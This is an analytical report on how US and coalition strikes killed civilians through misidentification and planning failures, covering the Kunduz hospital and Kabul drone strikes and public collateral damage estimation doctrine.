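The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and all sides in the conflict had agreed with MSF to respect the hospital's neutrality. When fighting reached the city in autumn 2015, MSF sent the coordinates of its four sites there to the NATO headquarters in Kabul, the US special operations task force, the coalition's northern command and the Afghan defence ministry. According to IBTimes UK's *Kunduz bombing*, the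 recipients assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates on.

An entry on the no-strike list still has to reach whoever fires the weapon. Aircrew supporting ground troops may not know their target before take-off, so they need a copy of the list on board or a working link to someone who has one.

A listed place can lose its protection if enemy forces use it for military purposes. Civilian hospitals have an extra safeguard under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. They lose protection only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has been ignored. Treating wounded fighters does not count as a harmful act. MSF treated growing numbers of Taliban patients in Kunduz that autumn and had them leave their weapons at the gate.

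### The attack on the Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that had been in Central Command's no-strike database since October 2014. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation. Central Command published U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) the following April.

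The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September. Two days later, US special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and took up a defensive position in the police chief's compound, where they expected to stay for 24 hours. By the night of 2 October they had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. That night, Afghan special forces planned to clear a Taliban-held compound that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service. It was about 500 metres from the Americans, who could not see it.

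The AC-130U gunship took off 69 minutes early because troops were in contact with the enemy. Smith (2015), reporting on Campbell's press briefing, wrote that the crew left without the usual briefing or current mission materials, which would have included the no-strike designations. One of the aircraft's main communications systems failed on the way, so the crew could not exchange certain critical information with several headquarters. Over Kunduz, the pilot took defensive measures against a ground threat, which made it harder for the crew to locate points precisely.

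The air controller with the ground force then radioed the coordinates of the intelligence compound. When the crew entered them, the sensors pointed at the middle of a field. The crew found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator reported the mismatch and asked whether this complex was the target. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Nobody on the ground could see what the crew was looking at, and the crew did not give them the complex's coordinates.

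The crew could see nine people walking around but could not tell whether they were carrying anything. When the navigator reported nine adult males, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that this inference directly violated the command's tactical guidance.

The crew then nearly discovered the mistake. The gunship moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, and an operator entered the coordinates again. This time they led to the real target, about 400 metres from the first compound. He thought it looked like a county prison. The navigator asked for a description, and the controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital fitted this description, so the crew went back to it, although the coordinates matched the other compound. Before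 firing, the crew asked whether the target was the T-shaped building. The controller, relying on the Afghans' description, confirmed that it was.

A description identifies a building only if its neighbours don't also fit it, and many compounds have a wall, several buildings and a gate. The coordinates were better evidence, but the crew had reason to distrust them after they led to a field. The people on the ground could not independently check the crew's choice, because they knew only roughly what the target looked like and could not see the building the crew was asking them to confirm.

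The gunship's crew watched the hospital and its surroundings for 68 minutes before opening fire at 2:08 a.m., so it had time to look up the location. It sent the building's coordinates to a higher headquarters only seconds before firing. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan also found that the ground commander had no authority to request this kind of attack. The strike would have broken the rules of engagement even if the crew had aimed at the right compound.

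### The calls, the casualties and the discipline

From 2:19, MSF staff and the UN's humanitarian office told several US commands that the hospital was under attack. The gunship kept firing until 2:38, so about 19 of the 30 minutes of firing came after the first call. During that time, officers passed messages through several levels of command and tried to work out who was shooting.

The American accounts differ on whether the calls helped. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the special forces commander on the ground eventually realised what was happening and halted the strike. Campbell had told reporters in November that the realisation came at 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. If he was right, the calls did not shorten the attack.

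MSF's review, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Surgical strike*, describes an attack that lasted more than an hour, with repeated passes. MSF drew on staff interviews, phone records, emails and photographs, and called the review a work in progress. The military investigators had the gunship's video and audio recordings, so their figure for how long the firing lasted is probably more accurate.

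The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its own staff. The US government relied mainly on MSF for these numbers, and nobody verified them independently.

The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. According to CENTCOM (2016), their commanders took only administrative measures, suspending some, removing at least one from command, and giving others reprimands, formal counselling or retraining. Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, a term that CENTCOM said is typically reserved for intentional acts.

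### MSF's demand for an outside inquiry

MSF objected to the armed forces investigating themselves. On 7 October 2015 it called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that examines alleged violations of the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol. The commission offered its services but needed the consent of the governments involved, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan had agreed when MSF (2015) published its own review in November.

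The army could partly answer the charge of partiality. The three generals who led the investigation came from outside Afghanistan, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. But they reported to Campbell, whose own command was under investigation. He approved only some of their general findings and rejected the rest as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike. He also replaced their recommendations with his own, though he kept several of their suggestions. The rejected findings may well have been peripheral, but an outside body's judgement on that would have carried more weight with MSF.

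MSF staff suspected that the attack was deliberate. Christopher Stokes, the charity's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have been "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy", but acknowledged that MSF did not know why and had no view from the cockpit. The charity pointed out that the gunship had concentrated on the main building, which matched the coordinates MSF had supplied, and had left the rest of the site comparatively untouched.

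The strike's precision is weak evidence of intent, because a crew that had mistaken the building for its target would have hit it just as precisely. The crew's questions about the mismatch and the building's shape also fit a mistake better than a plan, but they don't excuse the crew or the ground commander. Meinie Nicolai, president of MSF's Belgian section, argued that, on the military's own account, it was "incomprehensible" that nobody called off the attack, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016).

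MSF received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the report came out, but could not read the report until it was public. Seven months after the attack, MSF still had many unanswered questions (MSF, 2016).

### Missing entries and unread entries

Staff consulted the no-strike list before the Belgrade strike, but it gave the embassy's old address. In Kunduz, the crew did not consult the list, which had the hospital's correct location. More diligent notification would not have helped MSF, since the coordinates were already in the database and MSF had also given them directly to several headquarters. Embassy reporting rules and humanitarian notification deal with missing entries, but to prevent another strike like the one in Kunduz, the military had to get correct entries to the people who fire.

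Several changes after the attack aimed at this. CENTCOM reported that US forces had verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities in Afghanistan and now loaded the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on communications in flight. Campbell had more than 9,000 people retrained on the rules of engagement and issued a new tactical directive and a targeting procedure, both secret. He also recommended a review after every strike on a building and a backup plan for failed communications. MSF received details for contacting the US command centre directly, which might save some of the 19 minutes in a similar case.

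Loading the no-strike list onto the aircraft is a sound reform, but it works only if the crew looks up the right coordinates. In Kunduz, a crew that checked only the ground controller's coordinates would have found a field, or the intelligence compound, and probably no warning. The crew needed to look up the building it was aiming at. Central Command did not explain whether the aircraft's systems automatically warn a crew when it aims at a listed place. If the crew has to search the list itself, it may not do so when it already believes it is looking at a Taliban base.

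A copy of the no-strike list on board also goes out of date. If an aid group reports a new clinic an hour after take-off, headquarters will add it to its list, but the crew will again depend on the radio to learn about it.

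## Identifying people and vehicles under observation

The gunship crew over the Kunduz hospital could see nine people walking around but had no record identifying them. Observers usually have no such record for people and vehicles, so they infer who someone is from where he goes, whom he meets and what he carries. They often do this from drone video, which has no sound and rarely shows a recognisable face.

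Analysts combine the video with intercepted communications and informants' reports. If they have time, they also study a person's "pattern of life", meaning his routine and the people around him, to tell a suspicious trip from a commute. Positive identification is the point at which the evidence is good enough for a strike.

In a self-defence strike, the observers mainly have to decide whether a person is about to attack, and they may not know his name. US commanders did not know the name of Zemari Ahmadi, an Afghan aid worker, when they began following his car through Kabul on 29 August 2021. About eight hours later they killed him and nine members of his family.

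### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American rules of engagement have commonly defined positive identification as a "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military target. President Obama set a higher standard in his Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013, which covered strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. It required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed. The government has never publicly given either phrase a percentage.

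The two requirements address different mistakes. A team can correctly identify a bomber but wrongly believe the street around him is empty, or correctly determine that a courtyard contains one man but misidentify him.

Later presidents changed the standard several times. President Trump's 2017 policy required only reasonable certainty that the target was present. It generally kept the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but the rules for some countries lowered this to reasonable certainty for adult men. President Biden restored near certainty on both points in October 2022. In February 2025, American news organisations reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had loosened the Biden limits and given commanders more freedom to choose whom to strike. The April 2026 manual's advice to consider criteria for positive identification seems to leave commanders considerable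 choice.

The lower standard applied to the Kabul strike because commanders treated it as self-defence against an imminent attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, head of Central Command, said afterwards that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard.

### The white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where American forces were evacuating people after the Taliban takeover. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, commanders and the strike cell (the team that ran the drones and prepared strikes) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Some of these reports corroborated one another, while others conflicted. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

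The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using. Up to six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of 29 August. McKenzie gave a detailed log of what followed in a press briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a former official's analysis in Just Security, provides much of the innocent explanation.

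| Local time | What the drones showed | How it looked to the strike cell | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound, and a man there hands over a bag | The airport bomber had carried a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building in another compound | The cell apparently did not know whose building it was | It was the office of Nutrition and Education International, the American aid group that employed Ahmadi |
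| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | At about this time, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | Ahmadi had no connection to ISIS-K |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot of the car at the aid group's office | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a compound about three kilometres from the airport | The car had come closer to the airport than at any other time that day | Ahmadi had come home |
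| 16:51 to 16:53 | A man walks up to the car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a former US military contractor |

Azmat Khan, a New York Times reporter who helped reconstruct the day, said "He is doing his job" in Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022).

A drone fired a Hellfire missile into the car at 16:53. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the strike cell worked from Qatar, but Major General Chris Donahue, who was in Kabul, authorised the strike. McKenzie said that, to reduce the danger to civilians, the cell struck while the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it. These were real precautions, but the car had stopped in a family's courtyard.

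According to McKenzie's log, the team had about two minutes to look at that courtyard. CNN's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle* gives up to four or five minutes, which doesn't match the log. The cell reported only two adult men. The later official review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but the reviewer, Lieutenant General Sami Said, called the child "100% not obvious". According to Just Security, he also told The New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch.

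About 25 minutes of the footage became public in January 2022 after The New York Times sued for it. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* notes that the images are at times hard to make out. That partly supports Said, since a tired observer who expects two men could miss a small blurred figure. Just Security objects that after two decades of strikes that killed children, somebody in the cell should have been assigned to look for them.

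The CIA also saw signs of civilians, possibly including children in the car. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand) cites three unnamed sources who said the agency's warning came after the launch and seconds before the impact. It is unclear whether the military had told the agency it was about to fire.

The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. The dead were Ahmadi, his sons Zamir, Faisal and Farzad, his cousin Naser, and five younger children, including Hayat, who was two, and Malika, who was three, according to CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

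### How suspicion changed the evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Once the strike cell suspected the Corolla, analysts read ordinary acts as signs of an attack, and each reading strengthened their suspicion. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said acknowledged that analysts could also have interpreted the same intelligence as benign.

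An act is evidence of a bomb only to the extent that bombers do it more often than other people. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and plenty of people in Kabul carry computer bags. Suppose the car had a 10% chance of carrying a bomb after its stop at the compound, or odds of 1 to 9. The cell then observes a bag, some containers and a series of short stops. For each observation, the cell should multiply the odds by how many times more likely it is with a bomber than with an ordinary driver. Any overestimates of these ratios also multiply together.

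- If bombers and ordinary drivers do these things equally often, the chance stays at 10%.
- If bombers do each of them twice as often, the odds become 8 to 9, or about 47%.
- If worried analysts treat each as five times likelier from a bomber, the odds become 125 to 9, or about 93%.

The numbers are invented, and assuming that the three clues are independent makes the result more extreme. But the video is the same in all three cases, and the analysts reach 93% by overrating three weak clues.

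The report about supplies at around 11:20 is harder to dismiss, because it seemed to describe what the drones showed, and most people would probably have found it persuasive. However, the cell was comparing dozens of reports with the movements of a car that made stops all day, so some coincidence was likely. If each of 60 reports had a 5% chance of matching something an innocent driver did, the chance of at least one match would be about 95%.

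Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, and that the mistake was to infer that it referred to "that house and that car" in the video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McKenzie maintained that the first compound was definitely an ISIS-K site, since militants had fired rockets from it the next day. Yet Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still didn't know where the ISIS-K building was. If the compound was not an ISIS-K site, the cell had no good reason to follow the car, and everything it learned afterwards depended on that error.

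The bias also led officials to take a large fireball as proof that the car had carried explosives. Central Command's analysts later judged that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Outside explosives experts had pointed out within days that the nearby walls were still standing and the trees still had leaves.

The US military had information about possible civilian deaths within hours of the strike. Central Command later released 66 partly redacted pages of its first investigation, in which six of nine witnesses said they had learned in the immediate aftermath that civilians might be among the dead, one of them about 20 minutes after the strike. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children had died, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Three days after the strike, General Mark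 Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times had identified Ahmadi.

### Eight hours of watching

McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours and compared what it saw with all the available intelligence. In the same briefing he said that the team had worked under "extreme time pressure" and had no time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but not enough to learn its driver's routine. Watching the same commute for a few days would probably have made the jugs and passengers look ordinary.

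The cell spent only part of the eight hours on review because it was tracking several vehicles and handling other threats, though it watched none as closely as the Corolla. *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) reports that Said told reporters he had studied the data for weeks, whereas the cell had to absorb it and decide within hours.

Still, some useful checks were possible that day. The car reached the aid group's office more than seven hours before the strike, so someone could have tried to find out whose office it was. The answer would have given the cell a clear alternative to its theory. Ahmadi's employer was an American organisation, so learning this did not require a source inside ISIS-K. Extra hours of video helped less, because the analysts kept interpreting it based on the same suspicion.

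A requirement of near certainty might not have prevented the misidentification, since the people involved believed they had found a bomber. The requirement would have been harder to meet for the absence of civilians, because two minutes of watching a walled family courtyard cannot provide near certainty that there are no children inside.

### The three recommendations

Said, the Air Force's inspector general, had no connection with operations in Afghanistan. His team reconstructed the strike independently and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part. According to the public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. He made three recommendations:

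- The military should introduce procedures against confirmation bias.
- Strike cells should share their understanding of the situation more widely, including with supporting staff elsewhere.
- Commanders should review how strike cells check for civilians before firing.

The first of these included a red team, people who sit with the strike cell and argue against its conclusions. In AP's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said imagined a red team member telling the cell that an activity "could be nefarious" but "could also be very benign", and asking what exactly everyone was looking at.

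A red team needs the authority to delay a strike and enough distance from the cell to form its own view. Members who have only the same video and reports as the cell are not an independent check, but they can still ask what the day would have looked like if Ahmadi were an aid worker. Observers in Kabul could have checked this, because he spent much of the day at an aid group's office. The red team also needs to start early, because members who join when the car is already three kilometres from the airport have to argue against an apparent emergency. The Pentagon later hired civilian-protection staff whose work included red-teaming.

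The second recommendation dealt with the drone teams' reliance on a secure chat system, which was their only way to add context. Someone in the cell had to notice a typed message while handling other tasks. A senior official told AP that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. That caution seems fair, because the CIA's warning would have helped only if it had arrived before the launch, and the other supporting staff may have shared the cell's suspicion.

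Said limited his advice to urgent self-defence strikes in cities and called the Kabul case unique. Human Rights Watch's *Lost Innocents* (2022) rejects this, arguing that tense conditions are normal in war and that drone operators had made the same mistake many times. An earlier case supports the objection. In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than three hours before US helicopters attacked them and killed at least 15 civilians. Image analysts in Florida had reported children in the group. The army's investigator blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew.

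Outsiders cannot judge how well Said's reasoning fits the evidence, because the full report is secret. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* contrasts this secrecy with the Kunduz hospital inquiry, which the Pentagon published with redactions. The Pentagon also classified the review by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

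The inspector general, Said, left discipline to commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be disciplined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kabul airstrike*. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's aid group, had already called Said's findings inadequate and asked how there could be a mistake if no one had acted wrongly.

### How common misidentification is

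The military had studied the problem well before Kabul. In 2010, Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, led the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the US command. They used military records of incidents in Afghanistan and interviews with the forces involved. Lewis then drew on this and later work for a 2013 Pentagon study of lessons from the war. Both studies treated misidentification and the failure to notice civilians near a real enemy as leading causes of civilian deaths. Much of the underlying data is classified, so outsiders cannot check how Lewis and his colleagues sorted the cases.

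In separate work on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. This is surprising if one expects longer observation to prevent mistakes. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, which would make the comparison less fair, but Lewis also pointed to differences in the crews' training on civilian harm.

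The best public figures come from Iraq and Syria. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) analysed more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State, obtained through information requests and lawsuits. Each was a preliminary assessment of whether a coalition strike had more likely than not killed civilians, according to the complaint in *Khan v. Department of Defense* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2021). Reporters also visited about 100 of the sites where civilians had died.

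In its files, the military attributed only about 4% of cases to misidentification. At the sites the reporters visited, misidentification accounted for 17% of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. On average, these incidents therefore caused more than twice as many casualties as the others. One likely reason is that attackers who mistake a family for fighters aim at the house the family is in.

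The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so 17% may not be the rate for the whole air war. But the military's 4% is probably too low. Its assessors visited the strike site in only one of the roughly 1,300 cases, and generally relied on the military's own video and records. If the crew mistook civilians for fighters, an assessor who watches the same footage with the crew's description beside it may well make the same mistake. Central Command told The New York Times that mistakes happen because information is incomplete or misinterpreted, and that it investigated every credible report.

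### Waiting when there is no immediate threat

Tactical patience means delaying a strike when no one is in immediate danger, so observers can gather more evidence, find another way to deal with the target, or let civilians leave. Waiting has little downside if the suspect turns out to be harmless, but a real enemy may escape or attack later.

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of international forces in Afghanistan, restricted air attacks on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be, except in self-defence. Two months later, an attack near Kunduz caused the kind of harm the restrictions were meant to prevent. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel tankers, which had become stuck in a riverbed. A German colonel called in American jets, relying on an informant who said that everyone there was an insurgent. The pilots suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd,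 but the colonel declined. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. The colonel could have waited, because no troops were under fire and the tankers were not moving.

The UN mission in Afghanistan published yearly counts of civilians killed in air attacks by the Afghan government's side, which included the international forces.

| Year | Civilians killed in air attacks |
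|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 |
| 2009 | 359 |
| 2010 | 171 |
| 2011 | 187 |
| 2012 | 126 |

Civilian deaths from air attacks fell by 69% between 2008, the last full year before McChrystal's restrictions, and 2010, the first full year under them. The US Air Force counted roughly 5,000 weapons released over Afghanistan in each of those years, so a drop in bombing does not explain the fall. Deaths per 100 weapons fell from about 11 to between three and four, though this ratio is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same aircraft. Deaths from ground operations did not simply replace those from the air, since the UN's total for civilians killed by the government's side, by any method, fell from 828 in 2008 to 440 in 2010.

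It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from patience. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, and part of the fall in 2009 came before July. A few disastrous strikes can also change a yearly total considerably. The United States also sent tens of thousands more troops, who could see some targets from the ground and didn't need to rely on aircraft as often. Because the restrictions combined several measures, the UN figures cannot separate the effect of waiting from that of bombing fewer houses. The figures are good evidence that tighter rules can coincide with far fewer deaths at a similar level of bombing, but only moderate evidence for tactical patience itself.

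Many soldiers objected that the restrictions put them at risk. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops in the village of Ganjgal, and officers at a nearby base refused or delayed much of the artillery and air support the troops requested. Five Americans died. An army investigation blamed negligent leadership at the base more than the directive, which allowed fire in self-defence. But the objection still holds, because a cautious officer may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended, and troops under attack have no time to argue.

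Deaths among international forces rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010. The increase is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions, because there were also many more troops, and they were fighting in more dangerous districts. Lewis's studies found no sign that reducing civilian casualties had increased military ones. Killing civilians can also endanger troops later. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) estimated that a typical incident in Afghanistan in which international forces killed two civilians was followed by about six additional violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. This is a statistical association across districts, and fewer attacks later would not protect a platoon that needs help now.

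Tactical patience is easiest to defend in cases like the tankers, where everyone could see that there was time. It is harder to defend in the Kabul case, because the strike cell believed that a bomb could reach the airport within minutes. A rule that allows strikes only against immediate threats would not have prevented the Kabul strike, because the cell had mistaken an aid worker for an attacker and therefore believed that it could not wait.

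## Estimating harm to civilians near a target

The strike cell in Kabul set its missile to explode inside Ahmadi's car to spare anyone nearby. Collateral damage estimation is a formal procedure for taking this kind of precaution. An analyst works out how far a weapon's effects would reach, which civilian buildings lie within that distance, and how many people are likely to be in them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of the procedure. A newer edition dates from July 2024, according to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), so some details may have changed. The course that qualifies analysts lasts five days.

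### How far a weapon reaches

The method relies on a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. The radius combines the reach of the blast and fragments with two possible errors, since the weapon may miss its aimpoint and the aimpoint's coordinates may be slightly off. Specialists take the distance that covers 90% of cases for each error, then calculate the square root of the sum of the squared distances. If 90% of weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint and 90% of coordinates are accurate to within 8 metres, the combined error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. This allows for imprecise measurement, but not for measuring the coordinates of the wrong building, as happened in Belgrade.

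The analyst looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects within the radius around the target. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels. Each level uses more detail about the weapon and the surroundings than the last, which usually shrinks the radius but places more restrictions on the attack.

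At Level 1, the analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military target. The process stops if either confirmation is missing. The analyst then draws a radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal and uses imagery and the no-strike list to search this area for civilian objects, human shields and hazards such as chemical plants. The analysis includes even small buildings, and excludes only those that are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens.

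The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) told commands to base their estimates on images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without an image from the last 90 days can still produce an estimate but must tell the commander about the additional risk.

Level 2 applies to guided weapons and uses the largest radius for that class. At Level 3, the analyst considers a particular warhead and fuze. The acceptable risk at Levels 1 to 3 is a less than 10% chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing on open ground.

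Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger. The weapon normally has to explode underground or inside the target, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst also has to judge how sturdy each neighbouring building is, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff admit takes a lot of time and intelligence.

Level 5 produces a casualty estimate. An analyst needs one if civilian objects remain within the weapon's reach after the earlier levels, or if the target is "dual-use" (serving both military and civilian purposes). Everyone in the affected part of a dual-use building counts as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

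Planners can reduce the expected harm in several ways. They can set the bomb to explode underground, move the aimpoint away from a neighbouring house, or take account of a wall or hill that would block the blast. They can also choose the direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward. An explosion in the air spares buildings but is more dangerous for people outdoors. Some of these techniques make the attack less likely to succeed or riskier for the crew, so the commander has to weigh those drawbacks against the reduction in harm.

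### An example with invented numbers

Suppose planners want to hit the warehouse in the port town with a guided bomb that explodes inside it. An apartment block and a school stand close by. The Level 4 radius is 40 metres. To keep the example simple, it ignores people outdoors. For each building, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

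The casualty factor for a building is 1 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the radius, here 20 metres, and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half. All the numbers below are made up.

| | Apartment block | School |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from aimpoint | 18 metres | 28 metres |
| Total floor area (square feet) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Share within the radius | 10% | 50% |
| Affected floor area (square feet) | 1,200 | 6,000 |
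| People per 1,000 square feet, day | 2 | 20 |
| People per 1,000 square feet, night | 5 | 0 |
| Casualty factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Estimated casualties, day | 2.4 | 30 |
| Estimated casualties, night | 6 | 0 |

The total is 32.4 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 33, and 6 at night. For a commander who may approve strikes with up to 10 expected civilian casualties, the estimate is "low" only for a night attack.

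The population figures come from a regional table with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Commanders can replace them with better local information. The casualty factor is crude. If one corner of the school stood 19 metres from the aimpoint, the school's factor would rise from 0.25 to 1, and the daytime total from 33 to 123. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

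### The cutoff value and faster estimates

In the 2015 edition, the term for the limit (10 in the example) is "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The rules of engagement set this limit for each operation. If the day, night and special-event estimates all exceed it, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

A strike below the cutoff can still be unlawful. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so six deaths could be excessive if the target has little military value.

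The military removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such a value forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that it has a rigorous estimation process and updates it regularly. One argument for removing the cutoff is that commanders may treat it as an allowance. But without a fixed number, outsiders, and perhaps junior officers, have more difficulty knowing when a strike needs a decision from someone more senior.

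In dynamic targeting, an air controller, a forward observer or a pilot can make a quicker "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and normally don't allow it to include Level 4 analysis. Aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres need no formal estimate, because the danger comes more from where the rounds land than from their explosive power. The largest gun on an AC-130, the type of aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital, is 105 millimetres.

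### Unknown civilians in the Amiriyah shelter

The method does not count people whose presence is unpredictable, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also misses people who use a building in an unexpected way. If 100 displaced people slept in the school in the example, the night estimate would be 19 instead of 6. Both the day and night figures would then exceed the limit, so the commander could not approve the strike alone.

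On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American stealth aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs on a reinforced concrete building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. The bombs killed more than 400 civilians sheltering there.

Iraq had built Amiriyah as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran in the 1980s. American planners believed the government had since converted it into a military command bunker. They pointed to its strengthened structure, camouflage, fence and guards, and to intercepted military communications. The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that the planners had not known civilians were spending the night inside. Human Rights Watch had reported in 1991 that signs marked the building as a public shelter and that many civilians had used it throughout the bombing. It also argued that the United States should have warned people before attacking a place it knew had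 been a shelter.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a building can contain a command post and a shelter. Intercepted signals may show that officers work in a bunker, but not whether families sleep there. To learn that, somebody would have had to watch the entrances in the evening or ask people in the district. Striking at night usually protects civilians near offices and factories, but a shelter is fullest at night, and the bombs fell before dawn.

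Today's method did not exist in its present form in 1991. Planners using it would probably still have missed the families in the bunker, because it depends on the same intelligence. If they had known about the families, the method would have required them to treat the bunker as dual-use and count the people inside.

After the attack, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took closer control of targets in Baghdad, which air planners had previously had much more freedom to choose. Coalition aircraft hit only a handful of targets in the city during the remaining two weeks of the war. The tighter approval probably saved lives by reducing the number of strikes. A general who reads the planners' file is unlikely to discover civilians the planners missed, but he can consider whether the target is worth the risk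 that the file is wrong.

### Secondary explosions at Hawija

The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off munitions or fuel at the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude them because nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage, but they advise commanders to consider the extra risk.

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the US-led air campaign bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside detonated, destroying the surrounding industrial area and badly damaging nearby homes. American investigators counted 136 destroyed buildings. The Dutch government says the strike killed at least 70 civilians. *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a figure of at least 85.

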